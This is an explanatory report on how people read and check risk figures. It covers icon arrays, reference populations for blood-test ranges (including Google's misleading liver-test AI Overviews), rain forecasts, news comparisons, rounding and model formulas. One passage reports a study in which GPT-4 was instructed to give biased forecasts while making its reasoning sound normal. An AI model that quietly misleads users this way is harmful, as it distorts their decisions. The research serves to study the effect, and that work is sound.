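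When participants saw both versions, 66% preferred the bars, mostly because they found them easier to read. A third of those who preferred the array valued its extra information, such as the people who neither had a stroke nor died. The bars also gave readers a sense of the whole group because their scale ran from 0 to 100, an advantage they would lose if the scale stopped at 12.

Marie-Anne Durand and colleagues found in 2020 that people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, understood risks better from bar graphs than from icon arrays. Mielicki, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, in *Number Lines Can Be More Effective at Facilitating Adults' Performance*, gave college students ratio problems about COVID-19 and found that number lines could work better than icon arrays.

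Arrays did even worse when they replaced numbers instead of accompanying them. Tiede and Gaissmaier told 665 people how often each of six hypothetical multiple sclerosis drugs helped and how often it caused side effects. Some people saw only numbers, such as "67 out of 100", and others saw only arrays. Both groups were about equally good at choosing a drug, but people with arrays took longer and scored about 9 percentage points lower on questions about the frequencies. A time limit lowered scores by 15 points more for people with arrays than for people with numbers.

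These results are compatible with the Estatin experiment. All the figures for the multiple sclerosis drugs were already out of 100, so the arrays had no unequal group sizes to clarify. People also had to read twelve arrays without numbers beside them.

A third group saw three of the six drugs as numbers and three as arrays. They made worse choices than either other group. They also favoured the drugs drawn as arrays, choosing them 64.9% of the time after the researchers adjusted for whether the choice was a good one. An assistant that draws an array for one drug and gives only a percentage for another could therefore influence the user's choice, even if both figures are correct.

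### Graph literacy

Researchers measure graph literacy, the ability to understand information in graphs, with short chart-reading tests. In *Individual Differences in Graph Literacy*, Okan, Garcia-Retamero and colleagues (2012) tested its effect in 168 people, using a version of the drug problem in which the risk fell by 80%. In one variant, 2 of 100 treated patients died, against 80 of 800 untreated ones. Icon arrays raised the share of correct estimates from 48% to 64% among the less graph-literate half of participants, and from 51% to 87% among the more graph-literate half. The two halves did almost equally well without arrays, so the gap with arrays probably reflects how well they read the pictures.

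How much icon arrays help people with low numeracy therefore depends partly on their graph literacy. In *The influence of skills, message frame, and visual aids*, a study on preventing sexually transmitted infections, Garcia-Retamero and Cokely (2014) found that arrays were most useful to young adults with low numeracy but high graph literacy. People who have trouble with both numbers and graphs may get less out of either. Scalia and colleagues cite research showing that about a third of American adults have low graph literacy. An assistant usually can't tell which of these skills a user has, so giving the numbers and the array together is safer.

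### Misleading comparisons and wrong figures

Suppose an assistant gives the four Estatin numbers correctly and then concludes that the drug prevents 94% of deaths from heart attacks. If it also draws the two arrays, the user can see that a tenth of one grid is black and a twentieth of the other, which is a reduction of half. The Estatin experiment supports this only indirectly, because its participants, like those in the mammography problem, were not checking a finished answer.

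Arrays are much less help if one of the numbers is wrong. Suppose the assistant writes that 2 of the 100 treated patients died, when 5 did, and draws two black circles. The array matches the text and looks just as it would if the number were right. Okan and colleagues' graph-literacy experiment suggests how users would respond, because it used the same numbers, 2 of 100 and 80 of 800. With numbers alone, 42% of participants correctly worked out a reduction of 80%, and with arrays 73% did. If the 2 had been a mistake for 5, everyone who answered 80% would have been wrong, and the arrays would have led more people to that answer.

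Researchers seem not to have tested whether people notice wrong icon arrays planted among correct ones, nor to have tested arrays drawn by an AI assistant. But one experiment may have included a wrong array by accident. In April 2021, American health authorities paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare blood clot among about 6.8 million doses. Two days later, Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022) described the news to 1,052 people for *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects*. Some of them also scrolled through a million dots, one of which was red. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much the news had put them off the vaccine, people averaged 0.66 without the dots and 0.53 with them.

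In a second experiment, with 851 people, one group saw the red dot along with 10,000 green dots for the lives that the vaccine would save. The researchers based this number on the assumptions that 1 in 10 unvaccinated people would catch COVID-19 and that 1 in 100 of those would die. But among a million people, that makes 1,000 deaths:

1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1,000

Either the array had ten times too many green dots or the article misstates the assumptions behind it. Readers could not find such a mistake by looking at the dots, because 10,000 in a million looks as plausible as 1,000. They would need to know the assumptions and multiply them. The researchers did not ask participants whether the picture was right. Participants who saw the array averaged 0.50 on the same scale, compared with 0.52 for those who saw the red dot alone and 0.63 for those who saw no picture.

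An array can sometimes help readers spot a mistake in a number next to it. *Narrative visualizations*, a 2025 article on showing how risks add up, describes the vaccine array as one dot in a million but gives the risk as about 0.000001%, which is one in 100 million. The correct percentage is 0.0001%. Readers can catch this error without looking anything up, but they have to convert one figure into the other.

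The vaccine experiments measured people's attitudes rather than their understanding. Fansher and colleagues acknowledge that the picture may have worked by making the data look more trustworthy, or by giving people a sense of how large a million is, whether or not they paid attention to the red dot. If so, an array that wrongly showed one red dot instead of twenty could be just as reassuring.

An assistant might also draw an array that doesn't match its own text, such as eight black circles beside "5 of 100". Users could catch this by counting. When Tiede and Gaissmaier asked one group to type in the numbers the arrays represented, 90.7% of the entries were correct. Without such a request, many users may not count, especially those who judge by the coloured area. The closest experiment used bar graphs whose heights gave a different impression from their titles, labels or scales. In *When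 higher bars are not larger quantities*, Okan, Garcia-Retamero and colleagues (2012) found that people with low graph literacy were more often misled by the heights and overlooked the text. These readers would probably also miss a conflict between an array and its caption.

### Estimates that look like counts

In an icon array, a prediction can look like a record of what happened to real people. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a 68-year-old woman who fell twice in the past year and has about a 13% chance of breaking a bone within five years. BONEcheck, an online calculator, can draw her risk as a grid of figures. The number comes from a statistical model, but thirteen coloured figures in a hundred look like thirteen women who broke a bone during a study. Another calculator might colour a different number of figures, since not all calculators take falls into account.

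Even a real count only estimates the risk for future patients. If 5 of 100 treated patients die, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying risk is about 2% to 11%. This includes the 10% risk without the drug, so the apparent halving could be due to chance. Neither array shows this uncertainty, and converting both groups to 100 also hides how much smaller the treated group was.

One remedy is to draw a range. Recchia, Lawrence and Freeman (2021), in *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, showed 1,300 British adults a genetic report about a fictional woman with a variant of the BRCA1 gene, which raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The report gave her risks as ranges, such as 2 to 5 in 8 for ovarian cancer. Some participants read only the text, while others also saw rows of eight women with the uncertain part of the range marked by an intermediate grey,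 a gradient or arrows. No design was clearly better. On eight questions about the exact risks, people who saw an array averaged 3.75 correct answers, compared with 3.15 for text alone.

The experiment did not test whether people noticed how uncertain the risks were, and it had no comparison group that saw a single figure. In earlier interviews, one person thought the grey women had not had treatment. Recchia and colleagues also cite a study in which more people understood that a risk was imprecise from a description in words than from an array with a gradient. For a figure like the 13%, a caption saying it is a model's estimate may therefore work better than more elaborate shading.

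## Blood-test ranges without a stated population

The normal range for a blood test is a kind of probability. Laboratories usually choose it to cover the middle 95% of results from a group of healthy people, so about 5% of healthy people in that group fall outside it. The range depends on who was in the group, because healthy people's results can vary with sex and age. If an assistant gives only the upper and lower limits, the user can't tell which group they came from. In January 2026, Google withdrew some answers of this kind.

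### The liver-test summaries

In 2024, Google launched AI Overviews, which are AI-generated summaries at the top of its search results. In early 2025, the British Liver Trust, a charity for people with liver disease, found a misleading one for the question "what is the normal range for liver blood tests".

The charity explained the problem in the Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a May 2025 report with input from nearly 70 health organisations. The summary's ranges were accurate only for adult men, and it did not account for sex, age or ethnicity. Three of its references were American and one was Indian, and both countries use different standards from the United Kingdom. According to the charity, the results could differ by up to a factor of 10 from what British doctors consider normal. In the same report, Radiotherapy UK objected to a similar error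 in a summary that contained no range. It described skin reactions to radiotherapy as "redness", which is true only of white patients.

In January 2026, The Guardian published an investigation of AI Overviews about health. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reports that The Guardian found the liver-test summary took no account of patients' nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. The British Liver Trust (2026) called this dangerous because many people with liver disease have no symptoms until a late stage. A seriously ill person could compare their results with the wrong range, think they are normal and skip a follow-up appointment.

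Google removed the summaries for that question and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that both searches now gave only short excerpts from ordinary results. But The Independent reported that two searches using the abbreviation for liver function test, "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", still produced summaries. Google said it was reviewing these too.

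Google would not comment on individual removals. It said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and judged many of them "not inaccurate" and supported by good websites. It added that it works on broad improvements when summaries miss some context.

Google and the charity could both be right. An American hospital may publish a correct range for adult men, and an AI Overview may copy it accurately. The range becomes wrong only when a British woman uses it to interpret her own results. She may not discover the problem even if she follows the link and finds the same two numbers on the hospital's website.

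Naming the population would not have fixed every problem with the summaries. Vanessa Hebditch, the charity's director of communications and policy, said the summaries listed tests in bold, which made it easy to miss that the numbers might be for a different test. The summaries also included no warning that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. A normal range shows where healthy people's results fall. The chance that someone with a result in that range is healthy is a different conditional probability.

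The charity also doesn't state the population for its own figure that 20% of people with results outside the range have a completely healthy liver. If 2% of adults had liver disease, and all of them and 5% of healthy adults had results outside the range, then 1,000 adults would include 20 with the disease and 49 without it who had abnormal results. About 71% of those with abnormal results would therefore be healthy. That share would fall to 20% only if at least one in six of the people tested had liver disease. The charity's figure therefore probably describes patients whose doctors already had a reason to test them, and it could needlessly frighten someone who had a routine check-up.

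Specialists who already knew that ranges differ between populations noticed that the liver summary didn't state a population. We don't know how many ordinary users noticed. The British Liver Trust reports that 49% of Patient Information Forum members surveyed had seen inaccuracies or misinformation about their subject in AI Overviews. Nearly one in ten had evidence of users being affected, according to the Patient Information Forum.

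The charity, now called Liver UK, signed an open letter in November 2026 asking the British government for safety standards for AI health information. Liver UK (2026) says that AI answers can still present information from other countries that is wrong for people in the United Kingdom. Liver UK's *New liver disease guidelines* (2026) explains that new British guidelines, published the same month, recommend starting the check for liver scarring with a score called FIB-4, which combines blood results with the patient's age, so two people of different ages with identical blood results can get different scores.

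### One person in several groups

A 65-year-old British woman with type 2 diabetes belongs to many groups, including British women, people over 60 and people with diabetes. Liver disease may be more common in some of these groups, giving different figures for her risk. This is called the reference-class problem. A reference class is a reference population, except that it can also consist of days or events. Readers learn little from "Your risk is 8%" unless they know which group the figure comes from.

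Two such figures can be far apart, as a survey about a drug's side effects shows. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac) gave them a "30-50% chance of developing a sexual problem". He meant that three to five of every ten patients had one. Many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their sexual encounters. Gigerenzer and Galesic asked 190 adults in Berlin what such a statement meant in *Why do single event probabilities confuse patients?* (2012).

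Suppose we want to know how likely a 65-year-old Berliner who is good with numbers is to misread the statement. The survey offers three groups to which she belongs (the counts here are worked out from the published percentages):

| Group | People who misread the statement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 to 77 | 48 of 73 | 66% |
| High numeracy | 29 of 95 | 31% |
| Aged 60 to 77 with high numeracy | 13 of 21 | 62% |

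Both 66% and 31% are correct figures for groups she belongs to, but 31% is the worse guide for her. Of the 95 people with high numeracy, 74 were between 18 and 35, and young people mostly understood the statement whether or not they were good with numbers. An assistant that told her "31%, based on adults with high numeracy" would state the population truthfully, but she couldn't tell that most of them were much younger than she is.

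The group that matches her on both counts gives 62%, but it has only 21 people, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 79%. Matching her on more traits, such as sex and education, would shrink the group further, eventually to her alone. A larger group gives a more precise figure, but one that is less clearly about her. There is no general rule for how closely to match her, so two careful assistants could give her different numbers without either making a mistake.

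### What "a 30% chance of rain" refers to

The psychiatrist's patients misunderstood him because he had not named a group, so they supplied their own. People do the same with weather forecasts. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast meant. The choices were rain for 30% of the time, in 30% of the region, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases.

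About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the days. In the European cities only a fifth to a third did, and the most popular answer was the time. Europeans also most often picked the days as the least appropriate answer. Several people instead thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin said that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

Experience with such forecasts helped only a little. The mass media had used them in New York since 1965, in Amsterdam since 1975 and never in Athens, yet only New York stood out. People who had been exposed to the forecasts for more of their lives were slightly more likely to choose the days (a correlation of 0.2). Official explanations could add to the confusion. On its website, the Dutch meteorological institute explained a chance of 10% to 30% as rain "almost nowhere", as if the percentage referred to the region.

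People who misunderstand the reference class can see errors where there are none. Someone who thinks a "30%" rain forecast means about seven hours of rain expects some rain every time. If the forecasts are well calibrated, 7 out of 10 such days will be completely dry, and this person will wrongly count all seven as mistakes.

The misunderstanding may matter less for everyday decisions. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 56% among people who chose the "days" interpretation, 54% among those who chose "time" and 51% among those who chose "region".

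The researchers proposed telling readers that the percentage does not describe how long, where or how much it will rain, and that at least a trace of rain follows 3 out of 10 such predictions. They did not test this wording, and the evidence for similar fixes is mixed. Susan Joslyn and colleagues tried a simpler addition in one of three experiments with more than 450 college students, described in *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009). When the forecast gave the chance of no rain as well as the chance of rain, students were significantly less likely to think the percentage described a share of the time or the area, but only 52% of all the students in that experiment avoided both mistakes.

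*Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) is more sceptical. It notes that earlier attempts to clarify the reference class had improved understanding slightly, if at all, and argues that the test questions caused some of the apparent misunderstanding. People may take the awkward phrasing of "30% of the days like tomorrow" as a sign that the answer is wrong. More people chose a correct answer when the researchers replaced the phrase with one about the share of tomorrow's forecasts that included rain. The article also cites an American survey that asked about the same kind of forecast twice, with different answer options. Of the respondents, 29% answered one version correctly, 19% answered the other correctly, and only 7% got both right.

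The exact percentages from the five cities are therefore doubtful, but the ambiguity is real, since some people gave the same wrong meanings in their own words. Gigerenzer and Galesic say that naming the reference class is necessary but not sufficient, because some patients misinterpret a risk even when told which group it describes.

### Forecasts made with a biased assistant

Weather forecasters can check their percentages against thousands of earlier days. For a rarer event, such as an election or a financial crisis, a forecaster first has to decide which past events are similar enough to count, and one who skips this step neglects the base rate.

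*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) studied 991 people who had a chatbot to help them forecast. In November 2023, participants estimated quantities rather than probabilities in answer to six questions about the end of the year, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December and where an American stock index would close.

One group used a version of GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, with instructions to work like a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional forecasting record. It had to start from similar past events and their base rates, adjust for current information and give a range. A second group used the same model with instructions to be biased. It had to ignore base rates and comparison classes, take an extreme position, admit no uncertainty and make its reasoning sound normal. A control group used a weaker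 model instructed not to forecast.

When the researchers put the six questions directly to the two forecasting assistants, the biased one was further from the truth every time. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the superforecasting assistant. Its users did much better than these errors would suggest. The table shows the size of people's errors relative to how much errors varied in the control group, so lower is better:

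| Measure of error | Superforecasting assistant | Biased assistant | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all six questions | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Average, without the Bitcoin question | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Across all six questions, both assistants reduced the average error, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. One question, about Bitcoin's "hash rate" (a measure of the computing power behind the currency), had a large influence on this result. Some people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars, a far smaller number. The biased assistant's users gave much higher answers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant's users did significantly better than the biased assistant's users, who still did better than the control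 group.

The median error was almost twice as large with the biased assistant as in the control group, so the assistant seems to have made the typical user's answers less accurate. Much of its advantage in average error came from users making fewer wild guesses, a few of which can greatly change an average. Even a bad forecast can help someone judge whether the answer is in the thousands or the millions. The researchers ran the analyses without the Bitcoin question only after seeing the data, so these results need repeating.

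It is unknown how many users noticed the bias, because the researchers did not ask them. Participants also gave no forecast before consulting the assistant, so their weight of advice can't be calculated. The medians suggest that many people did not fully correct for the bad advice. On the migrant question, however, the biased assistant's users had about the same average error as the control group (0.68 and 0.71). Some users may have rejected an absurdly high number, or people in the control group may have made equally large errors on their own. Better forecasters did not seem to cope better with the biased assistant, although the researchers measured forecasting skill with only a few short questions.

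The study also can't show whether naming a reference class would have helped. The superforecasting assistant was told to use base rates, give ranges, and present arguments on both sides, and the biased one was told to do none of these, so any of these differences could explain the results.

### What readers can check when the group is named

Suppose a woman's liver test result is 45, and an assistant tells her that the normal range is 10 to 50 (these figures are invented). She has no reason to doubt that her result is normal. If the assistant instead writes "10 to 50 for adult men", she can see that the range isn't meant for her, even if she knows nothing about liver tests.

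Suppose the correct range for women is 10 to 35, but the assistant tells a woman that it is "10 to 50 for adult women". She couldn't detect the error from the answer alone. Naming the group might even make her trust the range more, because the assistant appears to have taken her sex into account. As with any wrong input figure, she would have to look up the correct one, ideally in the report from the laboratory that tested her blood.

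A chatbot could ask for a user's age, sex and laboratory before giving a range. That would make a mismatch less likely, but the user would still have to trust that the range was right for those details.

None of the experiments on rain, drug risks or forecasting compared AI answers with and without a stated population. Such a test would need three kinds of answer, each shown with and without the group's name: the correct range for the reader's group, a correct range for a different group, and a wrong range for the reader's group. The third kind would show whether naming the group makes people more likely to accept a wrong range.

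## News figures with comparisons added

In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016) tested whether a short sentence comparing a figure with something familiar would help readers. They used measurements from news articles, such as how many guns Americans own. They also altered some of the figures and asked whether readers noticed, whereas most experiments on how to present numbers give people correct ones.

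Such comparisons, which the researchers call perspectives, restate a figure as a ratio, a rank or a quantity in another unit. Online workers wrote them by filling in sentence templates. Hollingworth, in *BE Bites*, gives three examples:

- 300 million firearms is about one for every person in the United States.
- One million people, the number a storm left homeless in Honduras, is about 12% of the country's population.
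- 400 feet, the lowest height at which certain planes may fly, is about the height of a 40-storey building.

Barrio and colleagues then ran three randomised online experiments with over 3,200 participants. The comparisons substantially improved people's ability to recall figures they had read, estimate figures they had not read, and detect errors in figures the researchers had altered. The experiments on natural frequencies and icon arrays cannot show that those formats improve both understanding and error detection.

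Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) note in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* that the experiments covered only a handful of comparisons, and others may work less well. In *Improving Comprehension of Measurements Using Concrete Re-expression Strategies*, Hullman, Kim and colleagues (2018) built tools that automatically compare measurements with familiar objects. People rated the tools as helpful, but their estimates did not reliably become more accurate.

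The size of an error must also affect whether a comparison helps readers notice it. If a news article gave the number of American firearms as 3 billion instead of 300 million, the comparison would be about nine for every person, which few readers would believe. If it gave 330 million, the comparison would still be "about one" and wouldn't reveal the error.

### Why a per-person figure is easier to check

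President Joe Biden once said in an interview that a Central American initiative would cost "almost $800 billion". The true figure was $750 million, according to Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022), in *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*. Few people have any idea what such an initiative should cost, so either sum could pass. Dividing each by 325 million, roughly the population of the United States, makes the difference plain:

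$800 billion / 325 million ≈ $2,460 per person

$750 million / 325 million ≈ $2.31 per person

A listener who knows nothing about foreign aid still knows what $2,460 buys. At that amount per person, a family of four would pay almost $10,000, which seems far too much for one aid initiative.

The division makes the numbers smaller and puts them in a unit that people know from their own lives. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues found that smaller numbers help even without a familiar unit. In one experiment, 401 people learned the costs of eight government programmes under time pressure and then ranked them from memory. Random guessing would put 14 of the 28 pairs of programmes in the right order on average. People who had seen the total costs got 17.9 pairs right on average, and people who had seen the cost per person got 19.2. A second experiment, with 399 people, replaced the cost per person with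 an unfamiliar unit, the "capitol dome", worth $20 million. People who saw costs in domes ordered 19.9 pairs correctly, compared with 18.3 for those who saw the totals.

Domes would not have helped anyone catch Biden's mistake, however. The wrong figure comes to 40,000 domes and the right one to 37.5, and a listener who hears only "40,000 domes" can't tell whether that is too many. People can rank several sums if they can tell them apart, but to reject a single sum they need some idea of what it should be, and dollars per person can give them one.

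Converting a probability into a number of people may help readers notice an error. Suppose an assistant writes that a common painkiller causes a severe allergic reaction in 1% of users each year, when the true figure is 0.01% (these numbers are invented). Both look like small risks. But if five million people take the painkiller, 1% means 50,000 severe reactions a year, and 0.01% means 500. A reader might well doubt that an ordinary painkiller would still be on sale if it harmed 50,000 people a year.

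A familiar comparison can be more useful than an exact one. Microsoft, whose search engine Bing has used such comparisons, reports that Americans understand Pakistan's area more easily when it is described as twice the size of California than as five times the size of Georgia. The Georgia comparison is more accurate, but a rough comparison is enough for readers to notice when a stated area is ten times too large.

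### Errors that readers miss and errors they imagine

Readers often overlook mathematical errors in the news. In *Numbers in News Articles*, Appelman tested how numbers and maths errors in online articles affected 300 people. Several had trouble recalling or recognising the numbers and errors afterwards, and some reported errors that were not there. Whether or not they were right, people who thought they had seen an error rated the article and its source lower, and those who thought they had seen numbers rated the content higher.

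Researchers can test error detection better by asking people to point to the wrong figure. They can't measure it by asking only whether an answer contained a mistake, or whether people trusted it less, because someone who says "yes" may have mistaken a correct figure for an error and missed the real one.

People also miss errors that they know enough to catch. In an experiment described in The Conversation, people read stories one sentence at a time and decided whether each sentence contained an error. They caught about 30% of the errors, although their prior knowledge should have let them catch at least 70%. The errors were false statements rather than miscalculated figures, but the gap suggests that a comparison could also help by reminding readers of what they already know. For example, most Americans know roughly how many people live in their country, but they may not think of it when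 they read a number of firearms.

A comparison could also make readers doubt a correct figure. "One firearm for every person" may sound absurd to someone who has no gun and knows nobody who has one, because people easily forget that some owners have several. The correct 8% chance of cancer after a positive mammogram can look wrong in the same way.

### Round and precise numbers

Rough checks depend on keeping numbers in mind and calculating with them, and people do both better with round numbers. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022), 1,047 people read three news excerpts, each with two important numbers. One excerpt reported that the University of California had offered places to 28,752 of 41,282 transfer applicants. Some participants saw these precise numbers, and others saw 30,000 and 40,000. Everyone then tried to recall the numbers and to estimate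 a new one from memory, such as the percentage of applicants who were offered a place.

The researchers counted an answer as right if it was within 10% of the precise value, even for people who had seen only the round numbers:

| | Saw precise numbers | Saw round numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled numbers within 10% | 49% | 68% |
| Estimates within 10% | 27% | 60% |

People who saw round numbers also made fewer mistakes when calculating with whatever they remembered. They were half as likely to recall a number that was wrong by 100% or more. Most errors of that size came from recalling too many digits, such as 400,000 instead of 40,108.

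Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether people noticed wrong numbers, but rounding could plausibly help them do so. If an assistant wrote that 30,000 of 40,000 applicants got a place, "or about 40%", many readers would see that the percentage should be much higher. Fewer would try the division if the assistant gave the unrounded figures, 28,752 of 41,282.

Rounding can also make correct figures look wrong. The admission rate is 69.6% when calculated from the precise numbers and 75% from the round ones. If an assistant shows the round numbers next to the precise percentage, a careful reader will find a mismatch. The assistant has to say that the numbers are rounded, or round them less. The experiment compared only the two extremes, full precision and a single leading digit. When the researchers surveyed 72 people about what a newspaper should print, about 80% found two or three leading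 digits acceptable, as in "5.3 million" or "5.25 million".

Suppose an assistant writes that a drug helps 37.4% of patients. The arithmetic is correct, but the decimal makes the figure seem far more certain than it is. It comes from a small trial in which 40 of 107 patients improved, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 47%. Other trials found somewhat lower shares, and together the trials support only "about a third".

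A user may trust "37.4%" more than "about a third", which could look like a guess even when it is the more honest answer. Nguyen and colleagues describe earlier research which found that people avoid round numbers when estimating unfamiliar quantities, because an exact measurement seems unlikely to come out round. Surveyors who measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet are said to have reported 29,002 so that nobody would think they had rounded it.

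Readers can learn to spot excess precision as one sign of overconfidence. The Conversation's *Bad numbers make for killer headlines* objects to a newspaper report that the eurozone crisis would cost the world's poorest countries $238 billion, and asks why not $237 billion or $239 billion. Anyone can ask this about a forecast without looking anything up. If an assistant rounds everything, readers lose that sign, because a guess and a well-measured figure may both become "about a third".

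When an assistant rounds a drug trial's 37.4% to "about a third", the number becomes harder to trace. A user who searches for "37.4%" and the drug's name may find the trial, but "about a third" could come from many sources. The assistant can instead write "about a third of patients (40 of 107 in one small trial, and somewhat fewer in others)". The round figure is easy to remember and use, and the count lets the user check where it came from and see how few patients there were.

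### Comparisons built on a wrong figure

If an assistant makes Biden's mistake and adds a comparison, it will probably calculate the comparison from the wrong total, as in "$800 billion, or about $2,460 per person". The two numbers agree, but a reader can still catch the error because $2,460 conflicts with what they know about money and taxes.

Comparisons don't expose smaller errors. If the assistant swapped two digits and wrote $570 million instead of $750 million, the cost per person would be $1.75 instead of $2.31. Few readers know enough about US spending on Central America to question either figure. *To Put That in Perspective* (Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein, 2018) found that comparisons still improved people's comprehension after six weeks, so a comparison could also help readers remember a wrong figure for that long.

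Whether a large error shows depends on which comparison the assistant picks. Cao and colleagues generated three for a sentence about the Cincinnati Reds, a baseball team that spent over $100 million on salaries in a year. Suppose an assistant wrongly gave the sum as $1 billion. The table shows how each comparison would change:

| Comparison | With $100 million | With $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Per person in the United States | About $0.30 | About $3 |
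| Private high-end jets | 1 | 10 |
| Share of all US baseball salaries | About 4% | About 40% |

Three dollars per person doesn't sound wrong, and few people know what a jet costs or how many jets a baseball team's salaries could buy. But a fan would notice at once that one team can hardly pay 40% of all the salaries in the top American league, which has 30 teams. Only this last comparison sets the team's salaries against those of other teams.

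People who judge comparisons by readability may not choose the one that is most useful for checking a figure. Cao and colleagues asked participants to act as editors who wanted to make news articles more readable. On average, simple per-person comparisons did about as well as those that software had matched to the article's subject. For the Reds' salaries, however, readers given the per-person figure would miss the error.

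A comparison can also mislead even when every number is right. Cao and colleagues' other examples include a $100 million cut to the American military budget, which is about 30 cents per person, about 0.01% of the budget, or the price of a private jet. The first two make the cut seem trivial, while the jet makes it seem large. Units can also distort how people judge uncertainty. UCLA Anderson Review reports six experiments with over 1,600 participants in which people did not adjust enough for the size of the unit, and bigger numbers felt riskier. An assistant could therefore make a risk seem larger or smaller by changing the unit, and users would not detect this by checking the arithmetic.

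Each comparison also relies on a second fact, which may be wrong. The Honduras comparison treats one million homeless people as 12% of the population, which implies a population of about 8.3 million. If the storm was Hurricane Mitch, which struck in 1998, the country had only about six million people, and the correct share would be about 16%. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate Hullman and colleagues' tools with the comparison "7,700 pounds is 'about the weight of a car'", but a typical American car weighs around 4,000 pounds. Someone who knows that might doubt the 7,700, even if it is correct.

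When an assistant takes a comparison from a separate source instead of calculating it from the figure, the figure and the comparison can contradict each other. For example, it might miscopy the number of firearms in the United States as 30 million but correctly repeat that there is about one per person. A reader who remembers that the country has over 300 million people can see that one of these must be wrong. The contradiction can expose even an error that looks plausible by itself, which a comparison calculated from the wrong figure can't do because it would agree with that figure.

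But readers have to notice the mismatch. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, people read short paragraphs containing contradictory statements, and many did not notice the contradiction. When asked later what they had read, these people often remembered only one of the statements or neither, or explained the contradiction away. An assistant that finds a published per-person figure would do better to compare it with its own total before answering, and to tell the user if the two don't match.

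## A price model with its formula on display

A comparison lets readers check a finished figure against something they know. A formula shows which facts went into the figure and how much each one counted, but seeing a model's formula didn't help people catch its mistakes in the four experiments that Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) report in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In the first, second and fourth experiments, people who saw the formula were worse at catching mistakes, and in the third, it made no significant difference. The experiments included 3,800 people in total. The researchers had expected the formula to help, and they registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

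### The apartments and the model

The participants, American online workers, estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. They saw eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, its distance from the subway and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. They also saw a price from a linear model, which multiplies each fact it uses by a fixed amount and adds up the results. The researchers had fitted the model to real sales from 2013 to 2015. One version used only two of the facts:

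price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version used all eight. The researchers built the two versions to give the same prices, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for every apartment but one. Some participants saw the amounts in the formula. Others saw a "black box" that showed which facts the model used but not how much each one counted. The hidden and visible formulas were equally accurate, so any difference in people's estimates had to come from how the model looked.

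In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. A fifth group did the task without a model.

### The sum a careful reader could do

Apartments with more bathrooms tend to be larger and more luxurious, so a large amount per bathroom works well for most of them. It works badly for an apartment with many bathrooms and little space. To test whether people would notice, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment that had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give the amounts that produce its price:

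3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

Participants saw this rounded to $1.5 million. Anyone with the formula could redo the sum for one bathroom and get $816,000. The two extra bathrooms add the other $700,000, almost half the price. Few buyers would pay that much for them in a small one-bedroom apartment. Participants had also practised on a one-bathroom apartment of about the same size that had sold for $849,000.

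| Apartment (all with one bedroom) | Price from the two-fact formula | Actual sale price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bathroom, 750 square feet | $840,000 | $849,000 |
| 2 bathrooms, 750 square feet | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| 3 bathrooms, 726 square feet | $1,516,000 | None (invented) |
| 3 bathrooms, 350 square feet | $1,140,000 | None (invented) |

The arithmetic and the facts about the apartment are correct. The mistake is applying an amount that suits ordinary apartments to a very odd one, which is much like using a figure from the wrong reference population.

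The three-bathroom apartment never sold, so it has no true price. The researchers assumed that $1.5 million was far too high and counted estimates further from that figure as better error detection. A lower estimate doesn't show that the participant understood why the model was wrong. In three of the four experiments, participants also rated their confidence that the model had got each price right, but the researchers did not use these ratings to measure error detection.

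### What people did with the formula

People who saw the two-fact formula understood the model best. They guessed its predictions most accurately, with an average error $129,000 smaller than the worst group's. Yet on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's prices no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact black box.

People who saw the model's formula stayed closer to its wrong price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who saw a black box. Those with the two-fact formula estimated $1.48 million on average, only $20,000 below the model's price. The gap between the formula and black-box groups was statistically significant but small. The published analysis implies that black-box estimates were about $37,000 further from the model's price, or 2.5% of that price. People without any model gave lower estimates than the groups that had one, so hiding the formula did not solve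 the problem either.

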